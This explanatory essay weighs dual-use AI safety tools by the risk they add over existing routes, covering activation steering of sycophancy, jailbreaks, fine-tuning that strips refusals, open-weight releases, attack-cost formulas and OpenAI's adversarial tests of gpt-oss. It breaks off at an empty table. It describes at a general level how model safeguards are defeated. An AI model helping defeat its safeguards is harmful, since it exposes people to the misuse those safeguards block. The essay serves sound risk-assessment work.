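# Judging dual-use AI safety tools by the misuse they add to existing attack routes

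## The argument and the terms it uses

Many AI safety research tools are dual-use, meaning they help with protection or research but also help anyone who wants to cause harm. People who publish such a tool, or who put an AI model online for download, often defend the decision by arguing that attackers already have other ways to reach the same end, so one more changes little. This argument appears in the ethics sections of research papers, in company policies and in debates about law, and it is sometimes right. How often it is right depends on what the people using it compare and whether they have checked the comparison.

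In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) described a quick way to turn flattery up or down in Llama 2, a family of chat models from Meta. When a test question proposed eating only dessert at every meal, the model called this a great idea with flattery turned up and said it could not recommend such a diet with flattery turned down. The adjustment took less than five minutes to compute on one graphics processor. The researchers intended the method to make models safer, but they acknowledged in their ethics statement that other people could use it to push a model toward harmful, biased or toxic output. They published the method and the code. Someone who wanted toxic text from Llama 2 could already retrain the model a little or look for a phrasing that got past its training, so whether publication made misuse worse depends on how much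 easier the new method made it to get such text.

### Weights, refusals and the ways around them

A language model consists mostly of its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine what text the model produces from a given input. Llama 2, for example, came in sizes from 7 billion to 70 billion weights. An open-weight model is one whose developer has put the weights online for anyone to download, run and change. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers send text in and get text back through an app or an API, which lets other software connect to the model.

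The company behind a closed model can monitor traffic, filter requests, suspend suspicious accounts, and change or withdraw the model after release. A developer that releases a model's weights loses all of these controls. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an *International AI Safety Report* update on technical safeguards, point out that people can use and modify a downloaded model without any oversight from its developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses that the developer also cannot recall the weights.

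Developers train chat models to decline requests for harmful help. A trained refusal is a behavior added to what the model learned earlier, so the model may still have the dangerous knowledge. A safeguard is any measure against misuse, including refusals, filters and account monitoring.

A jailbreak is an input worded to make a model produce something it was trained to refuse. An attacker only needs to be able to send the model text, so jailbreaks work against closed models too. Bengio and colleagues collected developers' own figures on inputs designed to get around safeguards, for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. The success rate was falling, but attackers with ten tries still succeeded about half the time.

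Fine-tuning means further training a finished model on a small amount of new data. A hospital might use it to teach a model the format of the hospital's reports. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals. Bengio and colleagues cite analyses that found numerous open-weight models that users had fine-tuned for harmful tasks or to disable safeguards.

### Steering a model away from flattery

Activation steering controls a model's output by altering its activations as it runs, without changing the wording of the request or the weights. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next while the model processes a text. They are temporary and differ with every input. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "activation engineering" for this method in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. In one demonstration, they added a direction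 for weddings to the activations of a small model, GPT-2-XL. When they added it at the best layer, more than 90% of completions contained wedding words, compared with about 2% without it.

Panickssery and colleagues built a steering vector for flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, from multiple-choice questions in which one answer panders to the user and the other does not. They ran each question through the model twice, once with each answer letter attached, and subtracted the activations for the non-pandering answer from those for the pandering one at a chosen layer. The average of these differences over many questions is the steering vector *v*, which corresponds roughly to flattery. During a conversation, the software replaces the activations *h* at that layer with *h* + *cv*. A positive *c* increases flattery and a negative *c* reduces it, but too large a *c* makes the writing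 worse.

Steering is less precise than the dessert example suggests. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports a test of a similar averaged direction on true statements. Steering against flattery lowered the model's agreement with these too, so the vector was suppressing agreement in general. Steering can also reduce a model's ability. When Panickssery and colleagues subtracted the flattery vector from the 13-billion-weight Llama 2, the average probability of a right answer on a broad knowledge test fell from 0.63 to 0.58.

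Safety researchers still value the technique, partly because it takes so little compute. Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, steered a small Llama model away from sycophancy with about 1.1 times the normal compute and no retraining. Steering can also serve as a test. Panickssery and colleagues suggested deliberately pushing a model toward bad behaviour, since behaviour that a small internal push brings out might also appear in deployment. And if a push along one direction reliably changes one trait, researchers learn something about how the model represents that trait that its outputs alone would not reveal. The worry about misuse applies to all these uses. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026), which is about finding good steering settings with less searching, warns much as the 2023 work did that anyone who can predict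 which interventions work can use them in either direction.

Misusers can steer a model only if they have access to its internals, which Turner and colleagues noted that APIs generally do not give. Outsiders are therefore generally limited to steering open-weight models. Turner and colleagues also doubted that steering could teach a model new skills rather than bring out existing ones. Fine-tuning, the older route, was already quick. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest Llama 2 on 1,000 examples in ten minutes on two graphics processors. Their steering vector cut the processor time at least fourfold, but this saved only about 15 minutes of it, which makes little difference to an attacker who could already do the fine-tuning.

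### The argument, step by step

Written out, the case for releasing a dual-use tool runs like this:

1. The tool gives its user some ability X. (Empirical.)
2. The people who would misuse X can already get it another way, about as cheaply. (Empirical.)
3. So releasing the tool adds little harm to what would happen without it. (Empirical, though "little" already contains a judgement.)
4. When a release adds little harm, its benefits should decide. (A claim about values.)
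5. The tool has benefits, so its makers should release it.

A substitute route is another way for the same attacker to reach the same end, and the baseline is the situation without the tool. Marginal uplift is the ability that an attacker gains from the tool beyond what the best existing route already gives. Marginal risk is the expected harm that a release adds to what would happen without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework for marginal risk. In both terms, "marginal" means "additional", as it does in economics, rather than "small", so a marginal risk can be enormous.

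The locksmith Alfred Hobbs used this reasoning in 1853, when he defended publishing the weaknesses of locks on the ground that rogues already knew more than he could teach them. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) showed in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that AI researchers took the reasoning from the long dispute in computer security about when to disclose software flaws.

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) measured how public posts get into the answers of AI search engines, which is useful knowledge for a manipulator. The researchers defended publication on the grounds that would-be manipulators can already buy this know-how, whereas defenders need the measurements to set priorities. Yet they withheld their content templates and other tooling, because those would directly lower the barrier to misuse. In their judgement, then, the services already on sale were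 a substitute for the measurements but not for the tooling. One project can contain both kinds of item, so a single verdict on "the research" would have missed the difference.

The argument depends most on the claim that attackers can already get X as cheaply. "Attackers" covers both government hackers and bored teenagers. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that the people who gain most from a publication are capable enough to apply the result but not to have found it themselves. A route that experts use daily does not help someone who cannot follow it. "Cheaply" also has to account for skill, time and the risk of getting caught, as well as money. A jailbroken closed model and a steered copy of an open one might produce the same text, but the jailbreak leaves traces on a company's servers.

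If a substitute will exist in a year, releasing the tool today still gives attackers a year's head start, called the lead time. Each release also becomes part of the baseline for judging the next one. Because of this baseline drift, a new tool can look less risky than an identical one would have looked a year earlier, although it is no safer.

Evidence could settle much of this, for example from uplift trials, which compare how well people do a risk-related task with and without an AI model. But there is little such evidence. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model adds minimal risk if it only repeats what is easy to get elsewhere, but says most evaluations still don't compare models with such baselines. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls it unclear how much risk open-weight models will add compared with closed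 ones. Anyone who argues that attackers have substitute routes, without naming those routes and estimating the effort and money they require, is making an empirical claim they haven't yet supported.

No trial can test the claim that benefits should decide once the added harm is small. The claim assumes that a benefit to some people can offset a harm to others, and someone has to decide how much harm counts as small. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) argue from the maxim "first, do no harm" for a duty to withhold any hacking tool that helps misuse significantly more than it helps defence. Shevlane and Dafoe raise a different objection. They accept that it matters whether attackers would discover the knowledge on their own, but they want researchers to stop excusing a paper on the grounds that it adds only a little to the existing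 literature, and to ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to make.

### Total risk, added risk and net benefit

Someone who calls a release "low-risk" may mean that the total risk in the area is low, that the release adds little to it, or that the benefit outweighs whatever risk it adds. People on both sides of release debates switch between these meanings.

Suppose that email fraudsters cheat 10,000 people a year with existing software, and that releasing a new tool would raise the figure to 10,050. The total risk is high, but the added risk is 50 victims, an increase of half a per cent. The original 10,000 victims are not a reason to stop the release, because they would lose their money either way. Nor does the small increase show that email is safe. Whether the release is worth 50 more victims depends on its benefits. If it also lets mail providers stop 400 frauds,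 fewer people are cheated than before. If it brings its makers little more than a conference paper, the small percentage is a poor justification for the harm to those 50 people.

When nobody has an ability yet, the present risk from it is close to zero, so nearly all the harm that follows a release counts as added. Low total harm before the release is therefore no evidence that the release will add little. Low total harm afterwards would be evidence, because a release cannot add more harm than the total, but nobody can observe that total when deciding whether to release.

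A tool's benefits should be discounted for existing substitutes just as its harms are, because counting only the added harms but all of the benefits biases the assessment in the tool's favour. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether defenders, like attackers, would have obtained the knowledge anyway. In a test of steering against flattery over 50 scenarios, the best steering method of Bohacek and colleagues scored 0.33 on a sycophancy measure where lower is better, the same as the best written instruction to the model. A user who just wants a blunter chatbot therefore gains almost nothing from the tool, although it also shows which internal features drive the behaviour.

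Publication can also have benefits outside security, such as economic growth and scientific progress. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately left these out of their framework, but they conceded that such benefits might justify a publication that helps attackers more than defenders.

Researchers seldom do this weighing in public. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, audited 54 papers that each presented an AI agent for breaking into computer systems. While 57% mentioned that the agent or its methods could help attackers, only four papers, or 7%, explicitly weighed harms against benefits and stated a decision about release. Half of the 54 still made something directly usable public, either the full source code or the offensive prompts.

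## How to calculate the added risk

Four quantities are enough to write a tool's marginal risk as a subtraction. Real values are hard to get, but the subtraction still shows what someone would need to know before calling the risk small.

### What an attack costs

Suppose an attacker wants a model's help with something its developer trained it to refuse. Getting past the safeguards costs *b*. Everything else costs *r*, which covers skill, equipment, computing and whatever it takes to avoid capture. Let *A*(*c*) be the number of attackers a year who are willing and able to pay *c* for the whole attack, and let *H* be the expected harm per attack. A tool that lowers *b* from *b*₀ to *b*₁ then adds this much harm a year:

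*H* × [*A*(*b*₁ + *r*) − *A*(*b*₀ + *r*)]

An attack requires both *b* and *r*, so they add up. The attacker needs only one way past the safeguards, so *b*₀ is the cost of the cheapest existing one. Both rules are part of a planning method that *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) illustrates with a safe. A burglar can pick the lock or cut the safe open, so only the cheaper option matters. To overhear the combination, the burglar has to listen in and also get the owner to say it aloud, so those costs add up.

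A tool therefore adds no harm if it is no cheaper to use than the cheapest substitute route. If attackers can already get past a model's safeguards for $200, they will still pay $200 after a $300 method appears. The two terms in the brackets are then equal, so the added harm is zero, however dangerous the model is. The same reasoning applies to defenses. Schneier argued that doubling the key length in email encryption did almost nothing for security because attackers had much easier ways to read the messages than breaking the key.

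The added harm is also small when *b* is a tiny part of the attacker's total, because reducing *b* then barely changes that total.

The closest published version of this model counts cost in time instead of money. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote it for a developer who wants to show that the misuse risk from an AI assistant stays below some limit. They consider novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks on an attempt. One curve, *f*(*t*), describes how long such people will keep trying, and another, *p*(*t*), gives their chance of success after time *t*. With *a* attempts a year and damage *D* per success, the yearly risk is

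*aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) *dt*

Safeguards affect the calculation through *p*. Paid testers try to get a set of harmful requests answered, and the developer records how long they spend evading the safeguards, which shifts the success curve to the right. A tool for evading safeguards would shift it back to the left. The uplift is the risk with the assistant minus the risk with no assistant. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs and say that some of its assumptions are false, although a developer can set each one to err on the side of caution.

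Their version fixes the number of attempts and lets the chance of success vary, while the formula with *A* does the reverse. A real tool may change both. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by multiplying three numbers for each kind of attack: attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm per success. It calculates this product with and without AI, then adds up the differences for all kinds of attack.

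*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the damage from ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. It assumes 10 criminal groups, each making 200 attacks a year with a 6.4% chance of success and $0.8 million of damage per success, for a total of about $102 million a year. A tool that raised the chance of success to 7% would add nearly $10 million a year, even with no new attackers. The chance of success is part of *H*, so the full calculation for such a tool is *H*₁ × *A*(*b*₁ + *r*) − *H*₀ × *A*(*b*₀ + *r*).

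### The same tool with a weak model and a strong one

In this illustrative example, a tool cuts the cost of getting past a model's safeguards from $200 to $5. With a weak model, the attacker still has to hire experts and buy equipment, so *r* is $1,000,000. A strong model does most of the experts' work, so *r* is $1,000. We also assume that halving the cost *c* doubles the number of attackers *A*, and set *A*(*c*) = 1,200,000/*c*.

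| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost before the tool | $1,000,200 | $1,200 |
| Total cost after the tool | $1,000,005 | $1,005 |
| Fall in total cost | 0.02% | 16% |
| Attackers a year before the tool | 1.2 | 1,000 |
| Attackers a year after the tool | 1.2 | 1,194 |
| Attackers the tool adds | 0.0002 | 194 |

With the weak model, the tool brings in about one extra attacker every four thousand years. With the strong model, it brings in 19% more attackers. If the strong model also raises the harm per attack from $10,000 to $100,000, the harm the tool adds rises from about $2 a year to about $19 million a year, even though the tool itself hasn't changed. A researcher who published the tool when the weak model was current, on the grounds that it made no difference, would have been right at the time.

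*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* raises the same problem with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025. If a model can still be jailbroken, better reasoning makes misuse more practical, so a comparison made at release doesn't establish how much harm will follow. The framework proposes deciding in advance which changes should trigger a new evaluation.

Most of the extra attackers in the example are due to the strong model itself. Even without the tool, attackers rise from 1.2 to 1,000 a year, because the old $200 method works on the new model too. The tool adds only 194 more.

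This split depends heavily on the $200 method. If the strong model's developer had blocked that method and the next cheapest way past the safeguards cost $1,000,000, there would be about 1.2 attackers a year without the tool and 1,194 with it. The tool would then account for nearly all the harm. Attributing most of the harm to the model therefore requires evidence that the older method works against that model.

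Converting a small percentage increase into dollars also requires an estimate of existing damage. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion a year for the worldwide damage from cybercrime, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A tool that added 1% would add $5 billion a year on the central estimate, or between $1 billion and $10 billion across the range. This tenfold range doesn't include the uncertainty about how much the tool would add.

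### Different attackers, different prices

The number of new attackers a lower price brings in depends on the shape of *A*, and 1/*c* was only a convenient guess. With 1/*c*², the strong model would attract 43% more attackers instead of 19%. If everyone who wanted to attack already had $5,000 to spend, the tool would attract nobody new.

Oftedal (2015), in *The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe*, studied 40 plots and estimated that three quarters cost less than $10,000. A fall in *r* from $1,000,000 to $1,000 would bring the cost of an attack from far above the range most of these cells spent to well within it. But the estimates cover what the plotters spent, and some could presumably have paid more. The sample also excludes plots that nobody began because they cost too much.

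Criminals who want money calculate differently because they need to make a profit. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) models an attacker who goes ahead only if the chance of success times the value of the target exceeds the cost of the attack. An attack with a 10% chance of bringing in $11,000 earns $1,100 on average, so it loses $100 if it costs $1,200 and makes $95 if it costs $1,005. The $195 saving makes the attack profitable to repeat. Terrorists don't need to break even, and Schneier noted that some of them will die for their goal, whereas bored graduate students rarely resort to bribery or blackmail.

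*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) sorts attackers by six attributes: technical skill with AI, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The money scale runs from under $1,000 to over $10 million. A 2010 knife attack on a British member of parliament, at the bottom of the scale, cost at most about $75. The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo about $69 million.

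Two of Zhang's invented profiles show why an attacker's money alone is a poor guide to the risk a model adds. One is a radicalised microbiology graduate with several months, less than $1,000 and access to a university laboratory. An AI model that supplies textbook knowledge adds little for this person, though it might help with planning. The other is a gang of five with plenty of money and good technical skills that knows little about its target and wants a quick payoff. A model could help the gang most by supplying that missing knowledge. Zhang argues that unless researchers state which attacker they have in mind, their estimates of added risk will have different baselines and cannot be compared.

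The price of existing routes also varies between attackers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many users of open-weight models lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, and highly motivated users are the greater concern. A lower price makes no difference if someone has no wish to do harm. But an attacker who lacks the skill may face a *b*₀ of thousands of dollars for a job that an expert does for $200, and an easy tool could save that person nearly all of it.

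This is why "governments can already do it" is a weak defence of a release. Shevlane and Dafoe want assessors to consider all the likely wrongdoers instead of only the most capable. They add that different parts of a publication help different people. Working code helps people who couldn't have written it, and trained weights help people who couldn't have paid for the training. A proper calculation repeats the subtraction for each kind of attacker, using that attacker's values of *b*, *r*, *A* and *H*, and adds up the results.

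### What a price comparison misses

When routes have similar prices, whether an attacker knows about them can matter more than the price. A $300 tool that makes headlines could add harm even if a $200 method has circulated for years on an obscure forum, because the tool is the first route available to people who never visit the forum. The finding of zero added risk therefore applies only to attackers who already know about the cheaper method.

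How much would-be attackers know depends partly on the communities they belong to. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels for signs of how criminals use generative AI. Newcomers gained little from AI coding tools compared with the ready-made scripts that already circulate in these communities, while skilled members gained more, mostly by speeding up routine programming. The scripts were therefore a real substitute for newcomers, as people who favor releasing dual-use tools would expect.

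But Hughes and colleagues also found encouraging evidence that the models' safeguards were limiting new kinds of harm. If so, *b* was high enough to stop some people, even though jailbreaks were well known. The study came out in March 2026 and excludes governments and organised crime groups, so it is weak evidence about better-equipped attackers or later models.

A method that is cheaper per attempt can cost more per success if it often fails. A $5 method that works one time in fifty costs an average of $250 per success, more than a $200 method that always works. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), on the economics of finding software flaws, makes a similar point about open-weight models. These may save on fees, but the user has to cover computing, engineering and checking, and a cheap model that produces more false leads can make the checking more expensive. The paper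 recommends comparing the cost of the whole process at a fixed quality.

Getting past a model's safeguards can also make it worse at the task. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) gave this loss its name, and Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured how it changes as models improve. They ran 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions, mostly in biology. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, lost 33.1% of its normal score, while the larger Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. Under the strongest jailbreak, Opus 4.6 lost 2%.

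A jailbreak that makes a model lose a third of its correct answers is a poor substitute for a tool that leaves the model's abilities intact. With weaker models, such a tool therefore adds more risk than its price suggests. Stronger models lose less accuracy when jailbroken, so jailbreaks become good substitutes and the tool adds less risk, although the total risk is greater. This may not yet apply to longer tasks. In a preliminary test by Zhu and colleagues on a task that required the model to act and not just answer, some jailbreaks still reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%.

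The risk of getting caught also matters, and it is higher when the tool runs on a company's servers. Clymer and colleagues account for part of this risk by adding time to a tester's score whenever the developer would have banned the account. This works for the nuisance of opening a new account but less well for the fear of prison, which deters some people entirely and others not at all.

Scale also matters, because some costs recur. An attacker who pays $200 once and sends 10,000 fraudulent emails pays two cents an email. If the provider closes the account after every hundred emails and each replacement costs $200, the price rises to $2 an email. Two routes with the same entry price can support very different amounts of crime. In Hughes and colleagues' forum data, AI had its most disruptive effects in high-volume work, such as running bots and writing the first messages of a scam.

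Anterola and colleagues use one multiplier to account for several of these differences. They set it to 1 for a model that anyone can use through an API. It is lower for a model with restricted access and can be higher for one with open weights. The researchers guessed these values rather than measuring the differences.

### When two routes work better together

So far the attack routes have been substitutes for one another, so only the easiest one mattered. Two things are complements when having one makes the other more useful, as with a lock pick and a map of the building. An attacker who already has the map gains more from the pick. When a new tool complements what attackers already have, their existing resources are therefore a reason for more concern about the tool, not less.

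The risk added by improving two parts of an attack depends on whether the attacker needs both or only one. If an attack needs two steps and each has a 10% chance of working, it succeeds 1% of the time. Raising one step to 50% makes that 5%, a gain of 4 percentage points. Raising both makes it 25%, a gain of 24 points, which is three times the sum of the separate gains. The combined gain is smaller than that sum when either route is enough. Anterola and colleagues give the example of an intruder who can get in either by phishing (tricking someone with a fake message) or through a software flaw. If each works 30% of the time, at least one works 51% of the time. Improving one to 50% adds 14 points, but improving both adds only 24 rather than 28, because sometimes both routes work and the intruder needs only one.

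As a practical test, two attack routes are substitutes if attackers would drop the old one once they had the new one, and complements if they would use the old one more. The $5 tool and the strong model are complements by this test, because the tool was worth almost nothing until the strong model arrived.

AI models can complement each other too. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) reports that people could complete harmful tasks at much higher rates with two models than with either one alone. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) assumes that attackers will have both a weaker open-weight model without safeguards and a stronger closed model with safeguards, and calls these complementary resources. A developer who only finds that an open-weight model is inferior to the best closed one has tested whether it is a good substitute, but still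 doesn't know what the two could do together.

### How much a head start is worth

If a substitute will appear later, the harm added by the release is roughly the extra harm per month multiplied by the lead time *T*, minus the harm defenders prevent by learning of the problem early. In the strong-model example, the tool adds 194 attackers a year, or about 16 a month. If the substitute is six months away, that comes to 97. If early publication also lets defenders stop 60 attacks they would otherwise have missed, the net addition is 37 attacks, each with harm *H*.

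The monthly rate may vary. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden discovery of a jailbreak that worked on every request. With their example settings, risk took three months to cross the danger line, because a novice's attempt takes a long time. For slow attacks like these, the first months of a head start do less harm than you would estimate by multiplying a fixed monthly rate by the number of months. Quick attacks, such as fraud, can cause harm immediately.

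*T* also differs between attackers. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, treats the time each group needs to find a substitute as random, with a rate of *λ* per year and an average wait of 1/*λ* years. If a group has several independent routes, such as theft, its own research or a foreign release, their rates add up, and the wait ends when the first route succeeds. With three routes that would each take 18 months on average, the average wait is six months. If all three instead depend on the same foreign release, they are not independent, and the wait is closer to 18 months.

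The chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is exp(−*λt*), where exp is the exponential function. If an ability is worth *q* to the group, a release today therefore adds an expected *q* × exp(−*λt*) to the group's ability at that date. Commey gives an example in which attackers need five years on average to find a substitute and defenders need eight months. After one year, the release has added 0.82 units of ability to the attackers and 0.22 to the defenders, a ratio of 3.7. If the rates are swapped, the defenders gain more. Attackers who would never find a substitute, such as casual opportunists, get nearly the whole benefit of the release however much time passes. A government that already has an equivalent gains nothing, and withholding the model from that government may only deprive defenders.

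Early warning helps only if defenders act on it in time. Some developers give selected defenders a model before everyone else, and Commey calculates the chance that they will have protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at rate *μ*, attackers find substitutes at rate *λ*, and the private period lasts *τ* years, the chance is

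*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × [1 − exp(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)]

If defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months, a private period of one year succeeds 11% of the time. A longer period would barely help, because the chance of success cannot exceed one in nine.

All these rates are illustrative, and according to Commey, nobody has measured how long capable attackers need to find an adequate substitute. People often use the lag between closed and open-weight models of similar ability instead, which the UK's AI Security Institute put at four to seven months for hacking in July 2026. But a particular attacker may not be able to run and use an open-weight model as soon as it exists. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that the developers with the most computing power will probably discover dangerous abilities first, and that these will spread to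 others as computing becomes more efficient. That would give governments some time to prepare, if the developers tell them.

People also disagree about which substitutes should count towards *T*. Researchers often say that another group will publish the same result in a few months anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse and the one about existing literature, but they still count the chance that attackers discover the result themselves or learn it from each other. Their rule prevents circular reasoning. If three groups each expect the other two to publish soon, each can put *T* at a few months and conclude that its own paper does little harm. All three then publish, although attackers working alone might have needed years.

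## Open weights and the choice of comparison

How much risk an open-weight release adds often depends on what the assessor compares it with. A new model can look dangerous compared with a search engine but not especially dangerous if another company released a similar model the month before.

### Six steps for judging a misuse

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed six steps for working out what open models add to a particular kind of misuse:

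1. Threat. Name the misuse, the people who would attempt it, their resources and how they would go about it.
2. Existing risk. Establish how much of this misuse happens without open models.
3. Existing defences. Describe what already limits it, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Evidence of marginal risk. Show what open models add once those defences have done their work.
5. Ease of defence. Work out how defenders could respond to the addition, perhaps with the same models.
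6. Uncertainty and assumptions. State what the analysis takes for granted, for instance about how fast models will improve.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven published studies, one for each kind of misuse commonly linked to open models, and judged six of them incomplete. Four of the six gave no evidence for the fourth step. Gopal and colleagues (2023), for example, warned that released weights might help untrained people obtain a pandemic virus, but did not compare the models' answers with what people can already get from the internet or a jailbroken closed model. Musser (2023) showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write but left out the cost of spreading it through accounts that look genuine. Kapoor and colleagues expect that cost to outweigh the cost of writing, in which case cheaper writing would barely change the total.

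The one complete study, by Thiel and colleagues (2023), examined computer-generated images of child sexual abuse. As a baseline, they found that under 1% of the material on the forums they examined was both photorealistic and computer-generated. They also described existing laws and moderation, and traced most of the generated images to Stable Diffusion, a family of open image models.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete study may still be right, and they were applying a standard that the earlier researchers had not set out to meet. A study that fails to demonstrate an added risk does not show that the risk is small. The review is therefore a poor argument for releasing a model, though people can easily mistake it for one.

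The researchers had to remind some readers that "marginal" does not mean "low". They found considerable marginal risk in one of the two examples they worked through.

### Software flaws and fake sexual images

The first example is automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find flaws that an attacker could exploit. As of early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little to the risk. Attackers had long had fuzzers, programs that feed unusual inputs to other software until something breaks, and the researchers knew of no malicious user who had automated the search with an open model. Defenders could use the same models and had better access to their own systems. Keeping a model closed would not obviously stop attackers either, because a request to find flaws in code looks the same whoever sends it. ChatGPT and the open-weight Llama 2 both identified a recently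 reported flaw when the researchers showed them the code behind it.

This judgement depended on three assumptions: defenders would keep their better access to the best tools, they would spend money on using them, and the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved. The third assumption most needs monitoring with models such as GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from 2026.

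The second example is fake sexual images of real people, made without their consent. Substitutes existed here too, since people had used Photoshop for years and, by 2020, a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Kapoor and colleagues nevertheless found a considerable added risk, and there were already documented victims. Someone can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and once they share the result, people with no skill can use it on a laptop or a phone. Users can also easily get round an open model's restrictions on such images, whereas developers of closed models can enforce theirs.

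Attackers had older tools in both examples. Most people who search for software flaws have some skill, so the older tools were good substitutes for the new ones. Photoshop was a poor substitute for an open image model when the user was a teenager who wanted a fake picture of a classmate and couldn't draw. Open image models cut the effort of making such a picture from weeks of practice to almost nothing for a large group of people, and many of them then made one.

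The researchers admit that their six steps have three limits. The steps do not weigh a release's benefits against its added risk, or count what society loses when a developer holds a model back, so they cannot settle whether to release a model. They cover only misuses that someone has thought of. They can show that several parties, such as model developers and the platforms that host fake images, need to act together, but they cannot compel them to.

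### One model and four baselines

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker using a new open-weight model with its refusals removed completes some harmful task 28% of the time.

| What the attacker would otherwise use | Success without the new model | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 10% | 18 points |
| A closed model with working safeguards | 12% | 16 points |
| An open-weight model already out, refusals removed | 25% | 3 points |
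| A closed model with its safeguards defeated | 30% | Nothing |

A critic of the release can quote the 18 points and the developer can quote the zero, and both have done the subtraction correctly.

The right baseline depends on the attacker. For a skilled attacker it is the jailbroken closed model, so the new model adds nothing. Web search is harder to justify as the baseline for an unskilled attacker than it may seem, because someone who can't run the existing open-weight model usually can't run the new one either, and so gains nothing from it. The large figures apply only to people who can use the new model but could not have used the old ones, perhaps because the new one runs on a cheaper computer or because they had never heard of the old ones.

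People who call closed models safer usually assume that the safeguards work, an assumption Kapoor and colleagues want them to check first. A phishing email can read just like ordinary marketing, because the harmful part is the link, which the sender can add without the model. A model that refused to write persuasive emails would therefore have to refuse legitimate marketing requests too. However, the company that runs a closed model can look beyond a single email to the account, its payment details and its history of similar requests.

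The comparison with a jailbroken closed model assumes that jailbreaks will keep working. If the provider fixes the jailbreak, attackers fall back on the next best route. In the example, the new open model then adds 3 points, and it keeps adding them because nobody can withdraw it. The developers' figures that Bengio and colleagues collected favour the assumption so far, but a developer who relies on it is making an irreversible release on the expectation that other companies will keep failing to prevent jailbreaks.

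Estimates of added misuse can change with every release if the baseline is the open models already available. Open image models added a great deal to the misuse possible with Photoshop for making fake sexual images, but by 2024 so many were circulating that another of similar quality would have added very little, even though each victim would have been harmed just as much.

A developer can also compare publishing the weights with offering the same model through an API, which is closer to the decision it actually faces. Kapoor and colleagues mention this as one possible baseline. Customers can get most everyday uses through an API, so the developer should credit the open release here only with the benefits that need the weights, such as research on the model's internals or use in a hospital that cannot send its data elsewhere.

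### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025 is the fullest published application of this reasoning to a real decision. OpenAI had postponed the release in July to run more safety tests. The larger of the two models has 117 billion weights and fits on a single high-end graphics processor. The smaller has 21 billion and runs on as little as 16 gigabytes of memory.

Developers of earlier open models mostly reported how often their models refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, objected that this measures only the released version, which determined attackers will change. Such tests miss what *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, calls the "safety gap", the difference in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model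 without them. The UK AI Security Institute likewise argues that auditors need full access to an open-weight model, because tests of its inputs and outputs don't assess what people could turn it into.

OpenAI therefore modified gpt-oss as an attacker might. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could improve gpt-oss but not build such a model from scratch. They made one version that almost never refused, with no loss of general ability. They then trained further versions to be as good as possible at hacking, or at biology with the help of web browsing. They modified only the larger gpt-oss model and kept the resulting versions private.

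For comparison, the study used three open-weight models from Chinese companies, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that didn't refuse biology questions. This version represented the most help an attacker could get from o3 by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful job into innocent-looking questions. The study therefore covered two of the four baselines, closed models with their safeguards defeated and existing open models.

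The biology results for the specially trained model were as follows. The expert marks come from scientists whom OpenAI tested or consulted.

| Test | Expert mark | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
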